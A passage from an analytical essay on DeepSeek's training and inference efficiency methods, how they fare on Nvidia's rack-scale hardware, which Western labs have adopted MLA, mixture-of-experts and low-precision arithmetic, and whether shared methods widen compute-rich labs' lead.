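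DeepSeek's record gives this view some support. Its engineers designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". A lab in that position has a strong reason to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek also says that no open-source large model had used FP8 for training before V3, although the formats had been public for two years.

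However, Burke infers the motive from the circumstances, and American labs publish too little for outsiders to know how inefficient their attention mechanisms were. A shortage of money would also have had much the same effect as a shortage of chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes the cost of giant clusters as a barrier for smaller teams, wherever they are. Scarcity is therefore a better explanation for DeepSeek's effort in refining these methods than for their invention.

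### How DeepSeek worked around slow connections

The engineering methods DeepSeek used to train V3 on H800s are the clearest products of restricted hardware. The eight chips in a server are connected by NVLink, Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip link. To comply with the export rules, Nvidia cut NVLink's bandwidth from 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) on the H100 to 400 GB/s on the H800. These figures count traffic in both directions, so an H800 could send at most 200 GB/s, and about 160 GB/s in practice. Traffic between servers used a separate InfiniBand network, on which each chip could send only 50 GB/s.

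The connection between servers was therefore the slowest, so DeepSeek limited how often tokens used it. V3's training setup spread each layer's 256 routed experts over eight servers. If the router chose eight experts at random, they would be on 5.3 different servers on average. Instead, V3's router ranks the servers by the sum of the two highest expert scores on each, keeps the best four, and chooses the eight experts from those. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips. This halves the worst case from eight crossings to four, and reduces the average for random choices by at least a quarter, but a token sometimes misses one of its best experts.

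An unrestricted cluster would have had the same bottleneck between servers, although DeepSeek describes this rule as a response to the H800. The H800's NVLink was still 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, so it could deliver each token to about 3.2 experts per server without causing delays, and V3 needed only two on average. Faster NVLink would not have sped up the traffic between servers, which still runs at 50 GB/s per chip on some Blackwell systems.

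The slower NVLink ruled out tensor parallelism for training. In that method, several chips share each matrix multiplication and exchange partial results in every layer, which takes a lot of bandwidth. DeepSeek used pipeline parallelism instead, dividing V3's layers into 16 stages on different chips and passing small batches of text from one stage to the next.

Its scheduling method, DualPipe, also hides the time tokens spend travelling to and from experts. It pairs a batch moving forward through the model with one moving back, when the chips calculate gradients. While one batch's data is travelling, the chip does arithmetic for the other. The original version fed batches into both ends of the pipeline, which required two copies of the parameters. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, the two-way feed later proved unnecessary. DualPipe also reduces the time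 stages spend waiting for each other, so it can help even on chips with fast connections. Waiting still took about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step.

Communication also used processing power. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processor cores, about 15%, for moving data between InfiniBand and NVLink, adding up the experts' results and converting number formats. The fast matrix units in those cores were idle. When serving users, DeepSeek had the network cards transfer the data directly, which left all the cores free.

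Together, these methods seem to have made up for most of the bandwidth the H800 lacked. DeepSeek measured 432 trillion operations per second per H800 while training V3, using the same counting method as Nvidia's Megatron software. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion for the same model on 1,024 H100s. The two runs used different software and settings, so the figures don't show that the H800 was the better chip, but they make it unlikely that its lower bandwidth severely slowed V3's training.

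### What fast connections change

Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 systems connect 72 Blackwell chips in one rack through NVLink. Each chip can send 900 GB/s to any of the others, 18 times as much as over a 50 GB/s network card. V3's training setup spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and all 64 would fit in one of these racks. Tokens would then reach every expert over NVLink, so there would be no reason to limit each token to four servers or to use processor cores to move data between two networks. DeepSeek has since dropped the four-server limit anyway. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a redesigned way of dividing the work that lets tokens go to experts on any number of servers.

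Overlapping communication with arithmetic is still useful on fast hardware, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives a formula for when it can hide the communication completely. If a token's vector has *h* numbers and an expert's inner layer has *d*, running the expert takes 6*hd* operations. Sending the vector there in FP8 and the result back in BF16 takes 3*h* bytes. That makes

6*hd* / 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144 operations per byte

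for V4-Pro, where *d* is 3,072. A 50 GB/s connection can therefore keep up with a chip that performs 307 trillion operations per second, far below the H800's FP8 peak of about 2,000 trillion. At 900 GB/s, the limit rises to about 5,500 trillion, slightly above the FP8 peak of a GB200 chip. DeepSeek advises chip makers that bandwidth beyond this balance point brings diminishing returns.

DeepSeek reports that, in ordinary use, its newest overlapping software runs V4-type models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software that doesn't merge the two steps. It tested the software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

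Fast connections also raise the maximum speed at which a mixture-of-experts model can write. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates this limit for V3 with one expert per chip and 32 tokens at a time on each. Each token's vector has about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts, including the shared one, at 3 bytes per number for the round trip. At 50 GB/s, that takes

3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes / 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds.

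The chips alternate between two batches, so each of the 61 layers takes twice as long. A token therefore takes 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. At a bandwidth of 900 GB/s, the limit is about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures assume that arithmetic never causes a delay, so real systems are slower.

### Measured gains from rack-scale systems

Independent benchmarks confirm a large gain, but only in part of the range. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compared two Blackwell systems running DeepSeek-R1 in 4-bit precision. The B200 system has fast connections among only eight chips, while the NVL72 has them among all 72.

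| Tokens per second for each user | NVL72: total tokens per second per chip | B200: total tokens per second per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

The gain is largest at medium speeds, where the NVL72 can spread the experts over up to 32 chips, while the B200 system has to keep them within eight chips or send tokens over the slow network. At the fastest speeds, each system serves so few users at once that eight chips are enough. A chip in the NVL72 costs about 13% more per hour, so the two systems cost almost the same per token at 25 tokens per second, and the B200 is cheaper at 250.

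The size of the NVL72's largest advantage, and the speed at which it occurs, also depend on software. Three months earlier, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) had found in *InferenceX v2*, also from SemiAnalysis, that the NVL72 was almost three times as productive per chip at 60 tokens per second and hardly better at 130. In the May test, it was only 1.2 times as productive at 60 and had its largest advantage at 125. The 4.39 figure is therefore stronger evidence that fast connections help mixture-of-experts models than of how much they help in general. SemiAnalysis found a similar effect for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose peak throughput rose from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens per second per chip when the rack allowed its experts to spread over 16 chips.

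Labs can spread experts widely without such a rack, though each user's text then appears more slowly. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 144 H800s in 18 servers when generating text. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system connects 384 Huawei chips, so restricted labs also have access to this type of hardware.

Fast connections between chips matter much less for reading input (prefill). *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300*, from the developers of the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, reports a test of prefill alone on DeepSeek-R1. Each chip in a GB300 NVL72 processed only 14% more tokens than a chip of the same generation in an eight-chip server, but eight times as many as an older H200. Most of the improvement over the H200 therefore comes from the chip itself, including its 4-bit arithmetic.

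### What 4-bit arithmetic adds

*Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (LMSYS, 2025) helps separate the effect of lower precision from that of the hardware. LMSYS, which develops the serving program SGLang, ran DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on the same rack at two levels of precision.

| | Input tokens per second per chip | Output tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 attention, FP8 experts | 18,471 | 9,087 |
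| FP8 attention, 4-bit experts | 26,156 | 13,386 |
| Gain from lower precision | 1.42 times | 1.47 times |

With the lower precision, the rack was 3.8 times as fast as H100s on input and 4.8 times as fast on output. After dividing out the gain from precision, the newer hardware and its software account for speedups of about 2.7 and 3.3 times. Patel and colleagues report that the GB300 NVL72 reached far higher peaks, up to 65 times an H100's throughput in FP8 and up to 100 times with 4-bit numbers. These peaks are the most favourable points on the curves, measured on systems that Nvidia provided.

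Only some uses of 4-bit numbers bring this speedup. V4's expert weights are in FP4 but its activations are in FP8, and current chips multiply an FP4 number by an FP8 number no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

The published training figures come from Nvidia, which sells the hardware. Its Megatron paper reports 1,048 trillion operations per second for each GB200 chip when training DeepSeek-V3 and 1,233 trillion for each GB300 chip, or 2.8 and 3.4 times its H100 result. The paper attributes the gains to faster memory, more arithmetic capacity and built-in support for fine-grained 8-bit scaling, which DeepSeek had to imitate in software. Nvidia later reached 1,648 trillion on the GB300 and advertised this as about three times an earlier GB200 result of 606 trillion, but it is only 1.6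 times the GB200 figure in the Megatron paper. Nvidia says better software alone made the GB300 1.5 times as fast within six months.

### Memory is still scarce on the best hardware

Compressed attention is still needed on better chips. In another SemiAnalysis test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran on two racks, the GB200 with 192 gigabytes of memory per chip and the GB300 with 288. At medium speeds, the GB300 delivered 2.31 times as much output per dollar, although its chips cost 20% more to run. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the extra memory, which allowed the work to be divided more efficiently. Wu and colleagues also found that the speed of data connections has fallen further behind that of arithmetic with each generation of chips. A method that stores and moves less data may therefore be worth more on new chips than on old ones.

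| Method | First source | Did restricted hardware motivate it? | Value on unrestricted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture-of-experts | Google, 2017, from a 1991 idea | No | High, and higher with fast connections among many chips |
| FP8 training | Formats from Nvidia, Arm and Intel, 2022 | No, though scarcity may have sped up its use at scale | High, and Blackwell chips have fine-grained scaling built in |
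| 4-bit arithmetic | Microscaling formats, 2023, and Nvidia's NVFP4 | No, since the H800 has no circuits for it | High, but only on chips that support it |
| MLA | DeepSeek, 2024 | Possibly, through a general shortage of compute | High wherever memory limits the number of users or the length of texts |
| Sparse attention with an indexer | DeepSeek, 2025 | Possibly, as Burke argues | High for long texts |
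| Encoder-decoder split | Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University, 2024 | No, DeepSeek adopted it for agents | High for work that is mostly reading |
| Four-server limit on routing | DeepSeek, 2024 | Partly, but unrestricted clusters had the same bottleneck | Low within a rack, and DeepSeek has dropped it |
| Overlapping communication and arithmetic (DualPipe) | DeepSeek, 2024, building on earlier pipeline methods | Partly | Moderate, though the two-way feed is unnecessary |
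| Processor cores reserved for communication | DeepSeek, 2024 | Partly | Low where data no longer has to move between two networks |

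## What have compute-rich labs adopted?

Compute-rich labs use mixture-of-experts and low-precision arithmetic. Google described its Gemini 1.5 model as a mixture-of-experts ten months before DeepSeek-V3 came out. There is far less evidence that these labs use multi-head latent attention (MLA) or DeepSeek's later methods of shrinking the cache. Anyone can inspect a model with published weights, but the evidence about OpenAI's commercial models comes from press reports that rely on unnamed sources, and the evidence about Anthropic's comes from inferences based on prices.

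### Models with published designs

A model's released files show how its attention works, how many experts it has and how many bits each weight takes up. They reveal less about training, such as the precision of the arithmetic or any penalty for uneven use of experts. They also don't show where the developer got its ideas. Some developers name their sources in a technical report, but otherwise the best clue is how closely two designs match.

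The closest match to a Chinese design comes from the French company Mistral AI, which released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. ApX, a website that catalogues models' specifications, lists its dimensions:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 128 |
| Numbers in the compressed vector that MLA stores | 512 | 512 |
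| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 128 |
| Experts per token | 8, plus 1 shared | 4, plus 1 shared |
| Inner width of each expert | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 675 billion |

Four experts of width 4,096 do the same amount of arithmetic as eight of width 2,048, so Mistral in effect merged DeepSeek's experts in pairs. This leaves about 11 million ways to choose a token's experts, compared with 400 trillion in V3, but fewer and larger experts are simpler to run. Mistral almost certainly started from V3's design, because MLA doesn't require the 61 layers or the vectors of 7,168 numbers that the two models share. It seems to have trained the model itself instead of adapting V3's weights, since the expert layout differs and Mistral AI reports training all its Mistral 3 models on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

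Mistral switched to MLA after DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous. Mistral Small 3.1, released in March 2025, still used grouped-query attention (Raschka, 2025). A year later, Mistral AI's instructions for running Mistral Small 4 specified software written for MLA (*mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*).

But Mistral is not a compute-rich lab. Maier (2026) reports in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Mistral trained its October 2026 flagship, Mistral Large 4, on 3,800 Blackwell chips. Even if each chip matches three H100s, that is only about 1% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The other documented Western user of MLA is the chip maker AMD. *Introducing Instella-MoE* describes AMD's model, which uses a "gated" version of MLA and has only 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. Neither case is good evidence of what the labs with the most hardware do.

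Nvidia openly credits DeepSeek with one idea. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, it cites DeepSeek's 2024 paper on small, numerous experts as the standard design that its own compressed version improves on. Each expert layer has 512 experts and a shared one, and a token uses 22 of the 512. For long texts, however, Nvidia chose a different solution from MLA. Raschka counts 12 layers of grouped-query attention in the model, 48 expert layers and 48 layers of Mamba-2, a design from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton. A Mamba-2 layer keeps a running summary of the text that stays the same size however long the text becomes, so only the 12 attention layers add to the KV cache. Each stores two keys and two values of 128 numbers per token. In BF16, the total is

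2 × 2 × 128 × 12 × 2 bytes ≈ 12 kilobytes per token,

or less than a fifth of V3's 70 kilobytes. In the same format, the Mamba-2 summaries take up as much memory as the cache for about 16,000 tokens, but that cost does not grow.

Nvidia reports that the model produces 4.8 times as much text per second as Kimi K2.6, at similar accuracy, when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output. The Kimi series uses MLA, so the result suggests that a developer can match or beat MLA's savings without using MLA. The comparison may favor Nvidia's model because Nvidia ran it on its own serving software and ran the Chinese models on vLLM.

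In August 2025, OpenAI published the design of two models in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. Each token uses 4 of the larger model's 128 experts. The attention layers alternate between covering the whole text and covering only a window of 128 tokens, a pattern OpenAI credits to GPT-3, its model from 2020. The full layers use grouped-query attention with eight keys and eight values, each with 64 numbers. The larger model has 18 full layers out of 36, so its cache grows by about 37 kilobytes per token, roughly half as fast as V3's, though V3 is a much larger model.

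OpenAI released the gpt-oss expert weights in MXFP4 months before *DeepSeek-V4* described training a model for 4-bit expert weights. DeepSeek-V4 also uses 128-token sliding windows, as gpt-oss does. It is unclear how much the gpt-oss models reveal about OpenAI's commercial ones, because a company that guards its best methods has good reason to leave them out of a free release.

V3 is an unlikely template for Meta's Llama 4, even though Meta's switch from a dense model, Llama 3.1, to mixture-of-experts looked like a response to DeepSeek. Raschka describes the overall structure of Llama 4 Maverick as very similar to V3's, but Maverick keeps the grouped-query attention of earlier Llama models, has experts only in every other layer, and uses two experts of width 8,192 for each token instead of nine of width 2,048. Meta also had little time to copy V3, since Llama 4 came out in April 2025, a little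 over three months after V3, and V3's own final training run took about two months. DeepSeek's earlier papers on experts had been public for much longer, though. Meta trained Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in FP8.

Meta has stayed with sparse models since then. According to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the new model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion (5.1%) are active. This share is close to V3's 5.5%.

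Google's Gemma 3, released in 2025 and since followed by Gemma 4, uses none of the main Chinese methods. It is a dense model with grouped-query attention, and five of every six layers use a sliding window that covers only the last 1,024 tokens. Gemma 2 used 4,096-token windows in every other layer. Raschka traces sliding windows to the 2020 Longformer paper and reports that Google's own tests showed little loss of quality from them.

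Amazon announced its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. According to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026), 55 billion of the model's 1.1 trillion parameters are active for each token. The files Amazon released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, are labelled MXFP4. They contain 598 billion values, about as many as 1.1 trillion parameters would take up if software packed two 4-bit numbers into each byte and added the scaling factors. Nearly all the weights must therefore be stored in 4 bits each.

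| Model | In common with DeepSeek's designs | Main differences | Likely source of the common features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | MLA, most of V3's dimensions, a shared expert | Half as many experts, each twice as wide | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Instella-MoE (AMD) | MLA, mixture-of-experts | A gate added to MLA | DeepSeek, for MLA |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Many small experts, a shared expert, low-precision training | Mamba-2 and grouped-query attention, 4-bit training | DeepSeek for small experts, Nvidia's own work for 4-bit training |
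| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Mixture-of-experts, 4-bit expert weights, 128-token windows | Grouped-query attention | OpenAI's own earlier work for the windows |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Mixture-of-experts | Grouped-query attention, two wide experts per token | Unclear |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | Sliding windows, which DeepSeek used later | Dense layers, grouped-query attention | Longformer |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Mixture-of-experts, 4-bit weights | Runs on Amazon's own chips | Unclear |

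American companies have gone furthest beyond what DeepSeek published in their use of low-precision arithmetic. When Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super in 4-bit arithmetic, it tested whether switching to 8 bits near the end would reverse any loss of quality. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, the switch improved the loss but produced no lasting gain on any of Nvidia's tests, so the company used 4-bit arithmetic for the whole run.

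Four-bit weights also save memory on chips that can't calculate in 4 bits. In 8-bit form, Mistral Large 3 takes up 675 gigabytes, slightly too much for a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Nvidia's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* recommends the 8-bit version for a single server with newer chips, such as the H200, and Nvidia's 4-bit format for a single server with H100s or A100s. The weights take up less than 400 gigabytes in that format.

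### Chinese code and weights in Western products

DeepSeek also released some of the low-level routines, or kernels, that make its methods fast. In February 2025 it published FlashMLA for attention, DeepGEMM for 8-bit matrix multiplication and DeepEP for sending tokens to experts. The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang can use all three, so a company that serves an open model with either program may be running DeepSeek's code even if its engineers haven't read DeepSeek's papers.

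Western developers have written alternatives too. Mistral's recommended option for Small 4 uses MLA code from the American-led FlashAttention project. Nvidia wrote its own software for spreading experts over many chips in its large racks, and reports that it works for both Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which has twice as many experts.

Building a product on a Chinese model is different from adopting a Chinese method. A company that adapts Moonshot's weights gets MLA with them, without changing how it designs or trains its own models. Hsiao (July 2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers had recently launched products built on Chinese open models. At the same time, American labs were accusing Chinese labs of distillation, or training a model on another model's output.

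Individual users do the same on a smaller scale. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) describes a Los Angeles entrepreneur, Li Jianian, who installed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on his own server for some of the work he had done with Anthropic's Claude Code. Li considers it as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily tasks. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in the month to August 2026 were Chinese. American models still earned more, and Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

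These examples show that Chinese models are popular with American businesses, at least for cheaper work, but not that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has used a Chinese method in its own models.

### OpenAI's reported saving

In mid-2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI engineers had found a way to halve the cost of running the company's models, according to *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half* (Hess, 2026). OpenAI has not published the method. In *OpenAI压缩推理成本50%，对外发动价格战、对内严守机密* ("OpenAI cuts inference costs by 50%"), the Chinese journalist Long Yue (龙玥) quotes The Information's reporter, Steph Palazzolo, as saying that those involved did not even want to tell other OpenAI employees how it worked. They feared that other labs would soon copy the method if it leaked.

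A commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng, *推理成本砍掉一半以上，OpenAI摸着DeepSeek过河* (2026) ("OpenAI follows DeepSeek across the river"), adds that the saving came mainly from changes to the KV cache, again according to unnamed sources. It also quotes a claim that a few hundred chips can now do work that used to take tens of thousands. If OpenAI's overall saving was only about half, that reduction of around a hundredfold can apply to only a small part of its traffic.

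The commentary guesses that OpenAI was following DeepSeek, because MLA also shrinks the cache. The size of the saving is at least compatible with this. Suppose that storing and rereading the cache accounts for 60% of the cost of running a model with grouped-query attention. V3's cache is less than a seventh the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, and reducing that 60% by a factor of seven would lower the total to

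40% + 60% / 7 ≈ 49% of the original cost.

But several other methods shrink the cache by similar amounts, including Nvidia's Mamba-2 layers and OpenAI's own attention windows. Every lab that serves coding agents has the same bottleneck, so interest in the cache is weak evidence of borrowing. The commentary also gives as a reason that OpenAI had no discount like DeepSeek's for reusing the cache. Yet it describes OpenAI's prompt caching, a feature from October 2024 that reuses the cache and, according to the company, can cut input costs by up to 90%.

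The commentary also cites a rumour that suggests a different origin. The technology blogger Andrew Curran wrote that a team that had split off from OpenAI had developed a new architecture with much better memory efficiency and would soon announce its results. If he is right, the method probably came from OpenAI or its former employees.

The secrecy is another reason to doubt that OpenAI simply adopted MLA. DeepSeek had published that method two years earlier, so hiding it from colleagues would have protected very little. OpenAI could still have combined published ideas with unpublished ones into something that might be worth hiding. This is plausible because CSIS found that American companies were adapting DeepSeek's techniques in early 2025. No source with knowledge of OpenAI's method has said that it came from DeepSeek.

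New hardware is a less likely explanation for the saving. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. Press reports also put its saving at about 50%, but the chip was unveiled only a week before the stories about OpenAI's cheaper method, so the two savings are probably separate. OpenAI also signed a contract worth more than $10 billion with Cerebras, whose chips are the size of a dinner plate and keep data next to the processors. Both chips could lower OpenAI's costs further without changes to its models.

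### What the price cuts of 2026 show

In September 2026, *The AI Race Just Got Awkward*, a post on the blog insufferable.dev, argued that falls in the price of cached input prove that Anthropic and OpenAI have copied DeepSeek's cache compression. Cached input is text that a model has already processed in an earlier request. The post compares the prices of Claude Opus 5 with those of its successor, Opus 5.5, and the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol with those of GPT-6.1 Sol. The table adds Mistral Large 4, with prices from Mistral AI.

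| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | Cached price as a share of input price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | 10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | 5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | $0.70 | $0.07 | 10% |

The price of cached input fell by 60% at Anthropic and 80% at OpenAI. Part of this was a general price cut, since ordinary input also became 20% cheaper at Anthropic and 60% cheaper at OpenAI. Relative to ordinary input, the cached price halved at both companies. A smaller cache might explain this relative drop, which is modest beside the 437-fold reduction in the blog post.

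A halving is also hard to interpret, because the companies choose these prices. Anthropic and OpenAI had matched each other's prices for input and cached input on their earlier models, although the models surely did not cost exactly the same to run. Both then cut the price of cached input from a tenth of the input price to a twentieth. Mistral had adopted MLA by 2025 but still charges a tenth for cached input on Large 4, so the discount is a poor guide to how a model's attention is designed.

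The developers of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not have time to adopt DeepSeek's most recent methods. V4.1-Flash came out in September 2026, and both American models were on sale by 29 September. The main savings in V4.1-Flash come from layers that share a cache, which a developer would normally have to build into a model before training it. A few weeks is too short for that, so if either American model works the same way, its developer had the idea independently. The labs did have time to adopt older DeepSeek methods. MLA had been public since 2024, sparse attention (which doesn't require a new model) since 2025, and V4's merging of tokens since at least early summer 2026.

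Price competition is a simpler explanation. Liu reported on 30 August that OpenAI was cutting the prices of two existing models, GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 cost $10 per million output tokens, while Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40. The cut to Luna was as large as the fall in GPT-6.1 Sol's cached price, so OpenAI could make a cut of that size without launching a new model.

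For people who run agents, a cut in the price of cached input also matters more than a cut in any other price. In the coding sessions that Wu and colleagues measured, the model read about 5.1 million tokens of input, of which 67,000 were new. At Opus 5's prices, which include $6.25 per million tokens for writing new text to the cache, that input would cost about $2.94. At Opus 5.5's prices, with writing at $5, it would cost $1.34. More than four-fifths of the saving comes from the lower price of cached text. A lab that wanted to win customers from cheaper Chinese models would cut this price however its cache was designed.

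The prices do suggest that OpenAI's costs fell. In early 2026, OpenAI kept 39% of its revenue from selling model access after paying to run the models, according to the Ifeng commentary. If that average applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, input that sold for $5 cost $3.05 to process. OpenAI would then lose money at the new price of $2 unless its costs fell by at least a third. The halving that The Information reported would bring the cost down to about $1.53, so OpenAI's own secret method, whatever its origin, would be enough to cover the price cut.

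## Does adoption widen the lead of compute-rich labs?

A method widens compute-rich labs' lead only if it improves their models more than those of the labs behind them. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown worked out what happens when every developer gets the same improvement. Heim and Pilz later applied the argument to DeepSeek in their Just Security article.

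### Why the best-equipped lab arrives first

The 2023 paper treats a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that a developer spends on computing:

*p* = *f*(*i*)

The function *f* combines how much computing a dollar buys with how much performance that computing produces. Better chips and algorithms raise *f* for every budget. This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less. For example, training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Tucker and colleagues earlier described both effects for methods that need less training data, in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

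Suppose that a new capability requires 1,000 units of effective compute, and that efficiency triples every year for three developers whose hardware stays the same:

| Year | Large developer | Medium-sized developer | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 13,500 | 1,350 | 13.5 |
| 7 | 1,093,500 | 109,350 | 1,093.5 |

The large developer gets the capability in year 1, the medium-sized one in year 3 and the individual in year 7. By then the large developer has newer capabilities that the others lack. But it has ten times the medium-sized developer's effective compute throughout, so in this example its lead does not widen.

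Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to widen, mostly for reasons unrelated to shared methods. Large developers have raised their spending faster than others. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4 in 2023. Large developers also attract researchers who find new algorithms first, and some design their own chips.

The lead can also shrink if better performance stops being useful. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better-equipped lab gains almost nothing by improving it. Some office work may be nearing a similar limit. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that recent Chinese models do reasonably well on about 75% of the engineering tasks his company tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American ones. But Nathan Lambert, who writes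 the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models never finish catching up.

### Can compute-poor labs invent more?

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined how labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up for the shortfall. They could invent methods faster, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the labs with less compute more than the leaders.

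Ho thinks scarcity gives labs a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. Leading labs may prefer proven recipes, because a failed idea wastes more compute in a training run that is many times larger. But he expects the leaders to find at least as many new methods as labs with less compute. AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, so those with more hardware can run more of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

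Past inventions often took little hardware, however. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 methods used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one, where the paper gave enough detail. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. The experiments behind the original Transformer took roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the methods required almost no training runs, because they produce the same results as older methods but faster or with less memory. Some of these still need many chips for testing. For example, ZeRO, which divides the data structures used in training a model among chips, used hardware equivalent to about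 50 H100s.

These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps at scale. Barnett also notes that developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek itself developed 5 of the 17 methods he catalogued for V3. Excluding methods that needed almost no training, the compute used to develop a new method has grown about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be about 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a third of the compute for V3's main training stage. The median hardware would then be about 1,000 H100s, somewhat more than the 760 that a data centre can supply to Chinese customers without a licence under the November 2026 rule. DeepSeek and Alibaba could provide that much compute, but many university groups could not.

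Compute-poor labs can therefore keep inventing methods for at least several years. Proving that a method works in a very large model is harder for them, as the long trials of 4-bit training showed. A compute-rich lab can test a published idea at that scale itself, so a steady supply of inventions from China does not necessarily help Chinese labs catch up.

### Open methods and secret ones

Ideas spread more easily from China to the United States than in the other direction, because Chinese labs publish more. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that American labs were becoming more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4. Disclosure has fallen further since. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index dropped from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the 2026 AI Index, an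 annual survey of the field.

Secrecy can widen a lead even if every method helps all its users equally. If a lab with ten times another's effective compute finds a method that triples effective compute and keeps it secret, its lead grows to thirty times. OpenAI's unpublished method for halving its running costs may be an example.

Labs cannot keep their methods secret forever, because researchers change employers, other labs discover the same thing independently, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to look for it. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival within seven months from a rough description of the design. The rival's average accuracy score was 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much compute. Several labs released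 reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Ho repeats hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the idea in about two weeks.

Ho still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A lab that understood a rival's new method on release day might need another three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be unnecessary if they could copy everything. Staff moves help both smaller companies and leading labs, since some researchers leave OpenAI for companies such as Mistral, while others leave poorly equipped universities for the leading labs. Ho also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology was associated with a 2–3% rise in a firm's own market value. The comparison is loose, but an effect of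 that size is far too small to replace nine-tenths of a lab's hardware.

### Distillation

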